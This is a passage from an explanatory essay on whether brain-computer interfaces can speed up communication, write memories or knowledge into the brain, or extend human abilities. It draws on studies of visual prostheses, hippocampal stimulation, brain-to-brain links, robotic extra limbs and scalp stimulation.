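The essay is better known for its estimate that the senses take in roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour puts out. Each of the six million cones in a human eye, the cells that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, which makes about 1.6 billion for the whole eye. But Zheng and Meister count everything that the cones could transmit, while for behaviour they count only the information that matters to the task. If they counted only the part of the eye's signal that the typist needs to choose each key, it would also come to about 10 bits per second. Their case against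 faster implants depends only on the figure of 10 bits per second for behaviour, not on the ratio.

In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call the feeling that we have far more to say than we can get out the "Musk illusion". A person could think any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them are already there, but the person will think only one.

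### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the essay ignores the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said in a New York Times report that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight" (Zimmer, 2024). He published a reply with Andrew Pruszynski in 2025.

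His objection matters a great deal to someone designing a robotic leg, which has to stay upright without the user thinking about it. It matters less here, because a person working on a proof doesn't need to send balance signals to the computer.

Angle estimates the information in the movements that the essay leaves out. He takes 14 joints or groups of joints, allows each ten positions, and updates them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second, for posture alone. This assumes that each joint moves independently of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real joints don't, so the true figure must be a good deal lower. Like the figure for the eye, the 465 bits per second measures what the body could transmit rather than what the person chose.

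He also argues that people care about more than completing tasks. In a carnival game he invented, the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could signal each decision through a very simple implant and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss all the fun. This is a good reason to build rich interfaces for people who have lost movement or sight, but it doesn't show that a richer interface would make anyone better at solving problems.

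### More data than anyone can use

Bostrom had made a related argument in *Superintelligence*, mainly about getting data into the brain. He wrote that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex devotes a huge amount of specialised tissue to interpreting them. More data would do little for thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved. Because those parts make up most of the brain, an implant that improved them would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and engineers who could build one would have no reason to put it inside a person's head. He concluded that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and keyboard, with far less risk and expense.

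Estimates of the eye's capacity vary widely. Vinge put it at about a million bits per second, while Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit of 100 million for the optic nerve. Bostrom's argument works with any of these estimates. By his figure, the eye sends over 200,000 times as much information as a fast reader gets from a page of English. Speed readers can reach about 60 characters per second, but they understand less, even though their eyes work as well as before. Zheng and Meister also calculate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes.

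A person reading a difficult paper is clearly not limited by the amount of data reaching the brain. Some information may still be hard to take in by eye, and a direct connection might present it better. Whether a device can load knowledge into the brain is a separate question.

Bostrom's argument is weaker for output from the brain. The retina delivers millions of bits per second, but it doesn't help a person tell the computer something, and speech carries far less information, at 14 or even 39 bits per second. For output, his conclusion depends on whether people have much more to say than they can convey by voice.

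### Where the time goes

A healthy person working on a hard problem with an AI system might dictate a 50-word request in 20 seconds, read the 600-word answer in two minutes, and think about it for another two minutes and 40 seconds before asking the next question. Each round takes five minutes. An implant that sent the request instantly would save 20 seconds, or about 7%, allowing nearly 13 rounds an hour instead of 12.

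The same calculation gives a very different result for Harrell. Before his implant he could communicate at 6.8 words per minute, so the request alone would have taken over seven minutes and each round about twelve. At 56 words per minute, the request takes less than a minute. If he reads and thinks at the same speed as the healthy person, he can complete nearly eleven rounds per hour instead of five.

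These times are invented, and somebody who gives rapid instructions to a drawing program would spend a larger share of the round on output. The calculation also assumes that people would keep asking the same questions, but a faster link might change how they work, as Engelbart's writing machine would have done. If a hunch takes two seconds to have and 20 seconds to put into words, most hunches aren't worth checking. If the computer could check each one as soon as it occurred, people might check dozens and discard the bad ones early. A quick, convenient link could therefore help more than the time it saves would suggest. The person would still have to understand each reply, though, so replies would have to be very short for this to work.

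### Before thoughts become words

The best argument for a faster link is that the measurements so far have missed most of what people could convey. They all relied on speech, movement or something the person could later report. A person may have an intention, an image or a plan well before finding the words for it, and an implant might detect it at that stage. Jiang doubts that the gains would be very large, but agrees that existing measurements don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and that its size is unknown. Angle suggests that implants could connect brain areas involved in planning to robots controlled by AI.

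Words are a poor way to convey some things. Suppose a designer has pictured a machine with 12 parts and wants to tell the computer where each one goes on a grid of 1,225 positions, which is about 123 bits of information. Describing one position aloud might take a dozen words ("the small gear goes just above the large one, slightly left"), or about five seconds. The whole layout would then take a minute, at about 2 useful bits per second. With a mouse, at one click per second, it takes 12 seconds. An implant therefore has to beat the best combination of voice, mouse and pencil, which is much harder than beating the voice alone.

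The picture in the designer's head may also be less complete than it seems. Zheng and Meister point out that people feel they see a whole room in sharp detail, but dinner guests who close their eyes can recall very little of it. If mental images are similar, the designer may not decide where the twelfth part goes until they reach for the mouse, so an implant would have no earlier decision to transmit.

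On the other hand, nobody knows why human thought is so slow. Zheng and Meister estimate that the prefrontal cortex, the area most associated with planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains, yet even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time. They have found no convincing explanation for this. They also suspect that researchers see only simple activity in the prefrontal cortex because experiments use simple tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between the same two pictures, so the area may be doing more than anyone has measured.

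Even if an implant could read several half-formed plans at once, the user would need to check the result. Jiang notes that a word can be active in the brain when it is only one of several candidates, and the person may then reject it. Saying a 20-word sentence takes about eight seconds, while reading it takes between two and a half and four. If the implant produced the sentence instantly, the user could therefore confirm sentences two or three times as fast as speaking them, but not a thousand times. A user could go faster by trusting the implant without checking, or by conveying pictures that they can check at a glance.

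In remarks quoted by ElonX, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, offers a more radical idea, that a wide enough link might make the computer part of the mind. The two halves of the brain communicate through some 200 to 300 million fibres, and people feel like one person. Neither half has to put its thoughts into words for the other or wait for approval. If a computer could join the mind this way, counting confirmed messages would be the wrong way to judge the link. But the halves of a brain are made of similar tissue and grow up connected, while a computer would have to learn the brain's signals from outside, and the brain would have to learn the computer's. Neuralink's implant also has only 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 of those fibres.

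### How to find out

Researchers could give healthy volunteers difficult problems and an AI assistant, and limit how fast each volunteer can send information to the assistant: 2 bits per second for some, 5 or 10 for others, and no limit for the rest. The volunteers would need weeks of practice first. If results keep improving up to the fastest speech and typing, the link probably does hold people back, and a faster one might help. If results level off at 5 bits per second, a faster link probably won't help.

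This wouldn't settle whether implants can convey plans that people haven't yet put into words. To find out, researchers would need volunteers with electrodes in areas involved in planning as well as in the motor cortex. Each volunteer would design layouts that the software couldn't guess in advance, sending some through the implant and others with the best ordinary tools they could use. For a paralysed volunteer, those might be speech and an eye tracker, so a fair test of enhancement would also have to include healthy people's speeds with a mouse and pencil. The researchers would count only what the volunteer confirmed as correct. They would also run the software on random signals to measure how much of each layout it filled in by itself.

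If volunteers sent confirmed layouts through the implant much faster than healthy people can produce them by hand, that would support the idea of a fast stream of plans, and Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit. If the rates stayed about the same however many electrodes the researchers added, the limit would probably lie in forming the plan. The researchers would then have to give the volunteers new problems to solve with each link, because sending plans ten times faster might not make the plans any better.

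## Can a device put information or memories into the brain?

A device can put information into the brain if the information arrives as a sensation. Robotic hands already do this for touch, using the brain's map of the body. The visual cortex has a similar map of the field of view. Its arrangement is roughly the same in everyone, so a surgeon can predict where to stimulate to make a person see a spot of light at the lower left.

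Stimulation can also briefly make a circuit work better or worse without conveying specific information, which is mostly what memory implants do. Loading new knowledge directly, the way a computer copies a file, would require much more, and no published experiment has done it.

### Artificial sight

Electrical current in the visual cortex makes a person see a phosphene, a spot of light that comes from no real object. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of this work, describes an early prosthesis whose user read braille letters with 73–85% accuracy through six electrodes on the surface of the cortex. A braille letter is a pattern of up to six dots, so six phosphenes are enough for someone who already knows braille. With 64 electrodes, a camera and software that picked out edges, another blind person could walk between the objects in a room.

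Needle electrodes in the cortex need less current than surface electrodes and can sit closer together. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) tested a Utah array in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. According to the *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart produced separate phosphenes. After training, she located objects with 100% accuracy and recognised some letters, including the simply shaped I, L, C, V and O. Surgeons removed the array after six months without complications.

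An implant with a thousand electrodes won't necessarily produce a thousand-pixel picture. Neurons in the primary visual cortex mostly respond to edges at particular angles, and a pulse of current excites neurons with many different preferences at once, which no real scene does. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, built a model of this area that predicts what participants in earlier studies reported seeing. Their simulations suggest that the organisation of the cortex will limit the quality of artificial sight for the foreseeable future.

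An implant in the eye has come closer to restoring reading. PRIMA is a chip, two millimetres square, for people who have lost the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina. Glasses project near-infrared light onto the chip, which stimulates the surviving retinal cells. These cells and the visual cortex then process the signal, so engineers don't have to imitate that step. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) compared participants' vision with and without the glasses. NZ Optics' *Implant restores sight in AMD trial* reports that 26 of the 32 people assessed after a year had improved by at least ten letters on an eye chart (0.2 on the standard scale). Surgeons had implanted the chip in 38 people, so the success rate falls from 81% to 68% if the other six count as failures.

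Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential* reports that participants gained 25.5 letters on average and that 84% used the device at home for reading. Their average vision at the end was still around 20/400, so they needed letters about 20 times as large as a person with normal sight does. Half of the 38 participants had surgical complications.

Cortical implants are also making slow progress. Six blind people received one called Orion in 2018 and 2019. After six years it remained safe and gave them a measurable benefit, according to Koff's *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (2026). In January 2026, Neuralink was preparing to implant its own device, Blindsight, in a person for the first time, subject to approval. Musk warned that sight would start at low resolution, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight implant could help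 fully blind patients see* (2026).

Stimulating the visual cortex may improve vision as well as produce phosphenes. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports that visual function improved after such stimulation. If this happens often, researchers will have to work out how much of a user's progress comes from the device's signals and how much from recovery in the brain.

### Stimulating the hippocampus with a person's own pattern

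Researchers have no map that shows where to stimulate for a particular memory. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, therefore took the pattern of stimulation from each patient's own brain. They worked with eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find out where the seizures began. Some of the electrodes reached the hippocampus, a structure that helps to form new memories. Within it, neurons in an area called CA3 send signals to neurons in an area called CA1. The experiment had three steps:

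1. The patient looked at a simple image, such as a block of colour, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. Meanwhile, the electrodes recorded spikes in CA3 and CA1.
2. From the trials that the patient got right, the team fitted a model that predicts the spikes of the CA1 neurons from those of the CA3 neurons. The model is nonlinear, so two spikes together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.
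3. In a later session, while the patient looked at an image, the model used the current CA3 spikes to predict what CA1 would do if the memory were forming successfully. The system then stimulated CA1 in that pattern.

Patients did 37% better on this task with stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). In a second test, they were 35% better at recognising photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Both are relative gains, so a 35% improvement would take a patient from 50% correct to about 68%.

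Hampson said that the team could "'write in' that code to make existing memory work better". The patients saw every image themselves, so the team was not inserting a memory. The model also had no information about which image was on the screen. It imitated how CA3 normally drives CA1, whatever the person was trying to remember.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reported a smaller effect in 25 people from the same pool of patients. Among those with no history of head injury, correct recognition rose from 70.6% to 81.1%, a relative gain of 15%. The researchers concluded that people with past brain injuries benefit more, but in their combined averages the injured groups also gained about ten percentage points. They left out all pictures of buildings because one of the two kinds of stimulation had worsened memory for them,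 so the average benefit was probably lower than reported.

The benefit did depend on the pattern, though, and not simply on passing current through the hippocampus. When the team deliberately used a wrong pattern, patients without head injuries did about as well as with no stimulation, and the performance of those with serious head injuries fell from 70.6% to 60.2%.

Reviews from 2026 are still cautious. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* notes that nobody has yet established how far the result in the original eight patients applies to larger groups and other tasks, and *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls the approach "still largely exploratory".

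### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

Stimulating the brain at a fixed rate can make memory worse. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, Jacobs and colleagues (2016) applied 50 pulses a second while patients were learning words or locations. This worsened memory for both, whether the current went to the hippocampus or to the entorhinal area next to it. But Neuroscience News' *Weak Electrical Signal Used to Stimulate Brain and Improve Memory* describes a study in which eight of nine patients recognised faces better after pulses to the right entorhinal area, while four patients stimulated on the left didn't improve. With groups this small, it is hard to say whether the side, the pulses or chance explains the difference.

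Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, stimulated the brain only when a patient seemed unlikely to remember a word. Their 25 epilepsy patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, then recalled as many nouns as they could. Over at least three sessions, software learned to predict from each patient's brain activity whether they would recall a word. In later sessions, it triggered half a second of stimulation whenever the predicted chance of recall fell below 50%. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the probability of recalling the word by 15% in relative terms. In a comparison group, stimulation elsewhere made no reliable difference.

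This gain is small in absolute terms. The patients normally recalled about 26% of the words, and about half the words triggered stimulation, so a 15% improvement comes to roughly one extra word for every four lists. Neighbouring words on the list also seemed to benefit, which would add a little. Better predictions might help, because when given one word that a patient would recall and one that they would forget, the software could tell which was which only 61% of the time.

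A follow-up with 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, found that stimulation helped memory when the electrode lay near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. More recently, *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* related each stimulation site's connections to its effect on memory, which could help surgeons choose better sites.

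Ezzyat's system delivered the same kind of pulse whatever the word was, so the pulses can't have carried any information about the word. They helped the patients take in what they were reading, much as a good night's sleep might.

All the patients in these memory studies already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, mostly to locate epileptic seizures, and many had impaired memory. The studies therefore can't show how much a healthy person would gain.

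### Stimulating with a pattern for "animal" or "tool"

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, a 2024 follow-up to Hampson's study, Roeder, She and colleagues came closer to writing particular content. They looked for patterns of hippocampal activity that stand for kinds of object. Fourteen epilepsy patients memorised pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, a model found, for example, what the activity had in common across all the animal pictures and removed anything that the other categories shared. This produced a fixed four-second pattern for "animal" in that patient's hippocampus.

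In a later session, the team delivered this pattern while the patient looked at a picture of an animal, and tested recognition 15 to 75 minutes afterwards. On other trials they delivered the pattern for a different category. They had enough data to compare stimulated with unstimulated trials for 67 combinations of patient and category:

| Pattern delivered | Memory better | Memory worse | No clear change |
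| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same category as the picture | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Different category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

If the patterns carried content, the matching ones should have helped much more often than the others, but they produced only nine improvements against seven. Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns were less specific than they had intended. They suspect that pictures from different categories had too much in common, such as bright colours. But each combination had only about seven trials with the matching pattern, so by their own estimate the experiment had roughly a 10% chance of detecting a real effect.

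Nearly all the improvements came from patients with impaired memory who had stimulation on both sides of the brain. Four patients with normal memory also had stimulation on both sides, and none improved in any category with the matching pattern. Four people are too few to settle whether stimulation can enhance healthy memory, but the result is discouraging.

### One bit from brain to brain

In a brain-to-brain experiment, one person's recorded brain activity controls the stimulation that another person receives. Rao, Stocco and colleagues described the first human version in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014). During a computer game, EEG detected when the sender imagined a movement, and a magnetic pulse to the receiver's motor cortex then made the receiver move.

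In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) connected three people at a time to play a simplified Tetris in which the only decision was whether to rotate a falling block. Two senders could see the gap that the block had to fill, but the receiver, who made the decision, could not. A sender voted yes by looking at a light flashing 17 times a second, or no by looking at one flashing 15 times a second. EEG shows which light someone is watching because activity in the visual cortex follows the flash rate. A magnetic coil then delivered a pulse to the receiver's visual cortex, strong enough to cause a phosphene for yes and too weak to cause one for no. The receiver entered the decision using the same kind of flashing lights, and the senders had one chance to correct a mistake.

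Five groups played 16 trials each and averaged 81.25% correct, or 13 out of 16, compared with eight by guessing. In each group, the experimenters made one sender's vote wrong on ten of the 16 trials, and the receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

Each vote could carry at most one bit. On average, the reliable sender's votes shared 0.336 bits with the receiver's decisions, and the sabotaged sender's shared 0.051. The EEG needed ten seconds to read a vote, while saying "rotate it" takes one second. Even the reliable sender therefore conveyed less than 0.04 bits per second.

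The phosphene meant "rotate" only because the experimenters had told the receivers so beforehand, in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stimulating higher-level areas of the brain might eventually deliver concepts instead of flashes. That would require knowing what pattern of activity stands for a concept in the receiver's brain.

### No shared format

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that brains, unlike computers, have no shared format for information. Two computers can exchange a file because engineers have agreed on what each sequence of bits stands for. People build up their concepts through their own experience, and each concept involves many neurons that also take part in others. The neurons active when one person thinks of a whale therefore have no counterparts that a device could simply look up in someone else's brain. People get round this with language. The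 speaker puts a thought into words that both people know, and the listener uses the words to form a similar thought.

The argument is weaker for the senses and for movement, where brains are more alike. Even there, Ye and colleagues found that what a decoder learned from one implant applied only partly to another.

Stimulation produces activity, but long-term knowledge depends largely on the connections between neurons, called synapses. Years of practice at solving differential equations change many synapses, so that each new problem sets off a different series of steps, and there is no single pattern of activity for a device to copy. Stimulation can alter synapses indirectly, by making neurons fire together, but an electrode can't set thousands of them one by one.

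An experiment on rats might seem to contradict Bostrom. Deadwyler and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity from trained rats during a short-term memory task and used it to stimulate untrained rats, which then did better at the task, according to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*. *Delaying memory decline*, another review, describes the gain as improved working memory.

The patterns must therefore have something in common across rats. They may have carried the content of the memory, or only put the hippocampus into a good state for remembering. Either way, two rats doing the same simple task have far more in common than two people thinking about economics. The 2022 paper by Roeder and colleagues, several of whom worked with Deadwyler, describes such transfer as possible only "in a limited manner".

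### Could a device learn each person's code?

A device might not need a shared format if it could learn each person's own. Speech decoders already do this for signals coming out of the brain, and the brain can do some of the learning too. Fernández's participant needed training before she could recognise letters, and PRIMA users had to learn to interpret the signals from the chip. This supports Vinge's hope that the brain would learn to use whatever connection it was given. But these people learned to use a new kind of sensory signal, and they still had to read each word through it.

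To put knowledge into the brain, a device would have to learn the brain's code for it. Hampson's results suggest that software can learn something useful about one person's hippocampus in a few days. The 2024 study is the closest test of whether software can learn the code for particular content, and its results were weak.

More data might help. Roeder's team aimed for at least 20 successful trials per category. At about 15 seconds per trial, learning the patterns for 10,000 concepts with 20 trials each would take roughly 830 hours, much less than Casey Harrell has spent using his speech implant. Epilepsy patients keep their electrodes for only a short time, so someone with a permanent implant would be a much better test case. Twenty trials per concept may well be too few, but a good learning system could also use what it had learned about "dog" to learn "wolf".

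A device can learn only the patterns that already occur in a person's brain. To find the pattern for "whale", it has to record the person's brain activity while they think about whales. Someone who has never heard of a resistor has no resistor pattern to record. The device could instead combine ideas the person already has, as a teacher does when explaining that a resistor is a component that makes it harder for current to flow. It would have to activate the patterns for "component", "current" and "harder" in a way that also showed how they fit together.

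Researchers could test this by choosing one of 16 unfamiliar facts at random and delivering it by stimulating the brain outside its sensory areas. If the person then picked the right fact clearly more often than one time in 16, the device would have conveyed something new without using the senses.

Even then, it would have delivered roughly what a sentence does. The person would have saved the few seconds needed to read the sentence, but would still have to understand it, relate it to what they already know and practise using it.

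## Has any neural interface given people abilities beyond the normal human range?

Neural interfaces have given people abilities beyond the normal human range in a narrow sense. Healthy people have used brain signals to operate a robotic arm while both their hands were busy, which nobody can do unaided. But they were slow and made many errors, and no study has convincingly shown that a neural interface gives healthy people a lasting gain in general reasoning.

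The memory gains in patients and Neuralink's own claims about cursor speed aren't enough to show whether any neural interface has given people abilities beyond the normal human range. Few surgeons would implant electrodes in a healthy brain, so nearly all the experiments on healthy volunteers use devices outside the skull.

### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a 3D-printed robotic digit that straps to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls it by pressing on sensors under the big toes. The right toe pulls it across the palm, and the left pulls it up towards the fingers. It isn't a neural interface, because it responds to pressure rather than nerve signals, but it is a good test of whether a healthy brain can adapt to an extra body part.

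Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, trained 20 people to use the Thumb over five days. Participants spent about an hour and a half a day in the laboratory, using only their right hand for tasks that people normally do with two, such as building a tower of wooden blocks. They also used the Thumb at home. They improved on every task and got better at touching the Thumb to each fingertip while blindfolded. Doing sums aloud while building the tower didn't measurably slow them down.

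Another 11 people wore a Thumb that didn't move and did the same tasks with their five natural fingers. They outperformed the trained group on everything except tasks in which the Thumb took over part of the grip and freed the fingers for something else. After five days, the sixth digit was still mostly a handicap. Even where it helped, it was compared with using one natural hand, although most people can use two. Kieliba and colleagues conclude that users need long practice before they benefit.

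Learning the basics takes almost no time. Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, tested 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. All but four could wear and control the Thumb, and 98% managed to move objects with it in their first minute, typically taking four seconds per object. Young children and the oldest adults did worse. The test did not measure whether people could do anything better with the Thumb than without it.

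The training may also have changed how the brain represents the natural hand. Kieliba and colleagues scanned participants before and after the five days while they moved one finger at a time, without the Thumb. Each finger has its own pattern of activity in the sensorimotor cortex, and the patterns for the right hand became more alike after training. Those for the left hand did not, and the control group showed no significant change. But the difference between the two groups' changes was not significant (p = 0.16), so the scans don't establish that using the Thumb caused the effect. The effect seemed to have at least partly faded in 12 people who returned a week or so later.

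Nobody knows whether such a change is harmful. Lifelong pianists, who are skilled with their fingers, also have finger patterns that are more alike than those of novices.

### Every signal already has a job

The wearer controls the Thumb with their toes, so it works while they are sitting or standing but not while they are walking. Dominijanni, Shokur and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing human bodies with extra robotic arms and fingers*, call this the neural resource allocation problem. A new limb needs control signals, but the signals a healthy person can produce already serve other parts of the body. An amputee has spare nerves that used to serve the missing hand, and people born with six working fingers have nerves, muscles and brain tissue for the sixth. A healthy person who straps on a robotic finger has no spare nerves and no tissue dedicated to the extra finger.

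As a solution, Dominijanni and colleagues propose looking for variations in the body's signals that don't affect what the natural limbs are doing, which they call the motor task null space. Suppose the force bending the elbow equals biceps activity minus triceps activity. Activities of 5 and 3 give a force of 2, and so do 7 and 5. Only the difference moves the arm, so the sum, which is 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, could control a robot. More generally, if a matrix W turns a list of muscle signals into movement, any change v to the signals for which Wv = 0 leaves the movement unchanged.

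In practice, the sum isn't entirely free for controlling something else, because people tense both muscles to stiffen and steady the arm. Other groups have tried muscles in the forehead, behind the ear and in the torso. In *Human motor augmentation with an extra robotic arm without functional interference* (2023), Dominijanni, Pinheiro and colleagues tested an extra arm in virtual reality, and first-time users succeeded 74% of the time on average. The users controlled it with diaphragm movements, according to EPFL's *Cognitive strategies to augment the body with an extra robotic arm* (2023). People also need their diaphragms for speech, so this method might work better for jobs that require little talking.

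The signals did compete in one experiment in the 2021 review, in which eleven people pointed at targets with their own arms and with robotic limbs that they controlled through their torso muscles. They became worse at pointing with their own arms once they also had the robotic ones. They usually moved their own pair and then the robotic pair, and seldom moved all four limbs at once. People who take turns like this have gained a tool, much as a crane driver has, but not the ability to do four things at once.

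Sensory feedback has the same problem. Users should feel touch in an extra robotic finger itself, but when researchers stimulate the nerves or the brain, users feel it on a body part they already have.

### A third arm controlled by EEG

In 2018, Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio tested a robotic arm meant to be controlled without muscles. Fifteen healthy people balanced a ball with both hands while the arm beside them grasped or released a bottle. Participants triggered the arm by imagining the movement, and software monitored one EEG channel for a change in power. Dominijanni and colleagues give the median success rate as 72.5%, but the participants fell into two clusters, at about 85% and 52.5%, so only some could reliably control a third arm while using their own two.

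The arm had only one extra degree of freedom. Adding more is difficult because imagining a movement activates areas that also control the real hands, and EEG blurs the two signals together. In *Intuitive control of supernumerary robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded neural interface*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used attention instead of imagined movement. They strapped four small vibrators to each participant's arms, one for each command, and buzzed them in an unpredictable order. A buzz that someone is waiting for produces a bump in the EEG, known as the P300, roughly a third of a second later. To send a command, the participant concentrated on the matching vibrator.

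Ten healthy people practised for three days. Their success rate while also balancing a ball rose from 53% to 70%, and their balancing did not get measurably worse. In filmed demonstrations, one participant had a robotic arm pick up a cup and another put a straw in it, with both natural hands busy.

Each command set off a prepared movement, so the robots did most of that work. Choosing one of four commands conveys two bits, and one round of the four vibrators takes 1.6 seconds. Even if one round had always been enough, the participants would have sent at most 1.25 bits per second, about a ninth of Neuralink's cursor record.

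Attention is also limited. The P300 was about a third smaller when participants were balancing the ball, so the two tasks were probably competing for attention. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference by the third day between the success rates for sending commands alone (79%) and while balancing (70%), but with ten people, a gap of that size could easily be real.

An implant could in principle do much better. Monkeys and humans have learned to control groups of neurons, or even single neurons, in the motor cortex without impairing the use of their natural limbs. Dominijanni and colleagues consider this kind of control close to ideal for an extra limb, but think the surgery is too dangerous for healthy people.

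### Typing with a wristband

A device worn on the wrist can also pick up commands to the hand, without surgery. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) describes a wristband from Meta that senses the electrical activity of the muscles. The team trained its decoders on recordings from thousands of people, so a new user can start without calibrating the wristband, which isn't yet possible with implants.

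Users of the band wrote by hand at a median of 20.9 words per minute. That is about as fast as the faster of the two people who typed through an implant, but well below the average of 36 on a phone and a skilled typist's 120. Adapting the decoder to one person's handwriting improved its performance by 16%, which isn't enough to close the gap. The band's advantage is that it can be used where a keyboard is awkward.

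*LowKeyEMG* (2025) describes a system for typing with only seven hand gestures, which it detects from muscle signals. Four of the gestures cover the whole alphabet and punctuation, so each stands for several characters, and a language model infers the intended word from context. Participants typed 7.7 to 19.6 words per minute with one hand. As with speech implants, the language model compensates for a sparse signal, but typing this way is still slower than typing on a phone.

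### Weak currents through the scalp

Brain stimulation is the only one of these methods intended to improve thinking itself. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamps. This is too weak to make neurons fire, but it may make them slightly more or less likely to fire. Early studies reported improvements in learning and in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds.

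Pooled results have been much less encouraging. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter combined studies of single stimulation sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any kind of cognition they examined. A year later, Mancuso and colleagues argued that such analyses might have missed an effect. In their own analysis, they found a small benefit when people received stimulation while training their working memory, but little sign that stimulation helped without training. In 2017, Medina and Cason examined the spread of p-values in the published studies. A real effect should produce many very small p-values, but they found no such excess, which suggests that researchers had mostly published results that were positive by chance.

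Stimulation with alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. Grover and colleagues pooled more than 100 studies in 2023 and found modest to moderate improvements in cognition. The tasks, frequencies and participants varied widely across the studies, and some participants were older people or psychiatric patients, so the average is not a reliable estimate of the effect in healthy young adults.

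A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. That would be useful, but it is well within the normal range. A better score on a memory task also doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

### What a brain can learn to do with a new link

Even if today's devices are limited, the brain might adapt to better ones with practice. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested the limits of such learning in monkeys that controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex.

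Neurons there are densely connected, so they don't vary independently. Their activity is limited to certain combinations, which researchers call the intrinsic manifold. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, so the only possible pairs are 10 and 10, 20 and 20, and so on. If the cursor's speed depends on the sum of the two rates, the monkey can control it. If the experimenter then reverses the direction, so that more firing moves the cursor left instead of right, the monkey only has to use its old patterns for new purposes. But if the speed depends on the difference between the rates, the cursor stays still until the monkey learns to fire one neuron without the other.

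Sadtler's team did the equivalent with dozens of neurons. As *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* summarises it, the monkeys quickly learned the mappings that fitted their existing patterns of neural activity, but learned the others much more slowly or not at all.

The limit depends partly on training time. In 2019, Oby and colleagues trained monkeys on the difficult kind of mapping in steps over several days, and the animals developed new patterns of neural activity. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports that people's patterns also changed as they learned to use an EEG interface, although EEG is too coarse to show what individual neurons were doing.

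The brain learns to use a device quickly when the device fits what the brain already does. When the fit is poor, even learning to move a cursor takes days of training. Vinge's hope that the brain would learn to use whatever connection it got therefore needs qualifying. No one has tried such training with a link meant to help with abstract thought.

### Can the cortex take on new work?

A more ambitious hope is that part of the cortex could be repurposed for the new device. People often cite amputees as evidence, because brain maps seem to show that after someone loses a hand, neighbouring body parts take over the cortex that used to serve the hand.

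Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that this apparent reorganisation is largely an illusion created by how researchers draw brain maps. A map usually labels each patch of cortex with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the hand and 2 to the lips, so it is labelled "hand". After an amputation, the hand's input disappears and the lips' input is still 2, so the label changes to "lips" even though the patch has gained no new input. Practice can strengthen such existing inputs, which may explain impressive recoveries, but on their view it doesn't enable the tissue to perform a new kind of computation.

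Makin, who also led the Third Thumb research, had earlier challenged the related idea that phantom pain comes from the brain's reorganisation after an amputation. Makin, Scholz and colleagues found in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (2015) that amputees' pain was independent of how much their brain maps had shifted.

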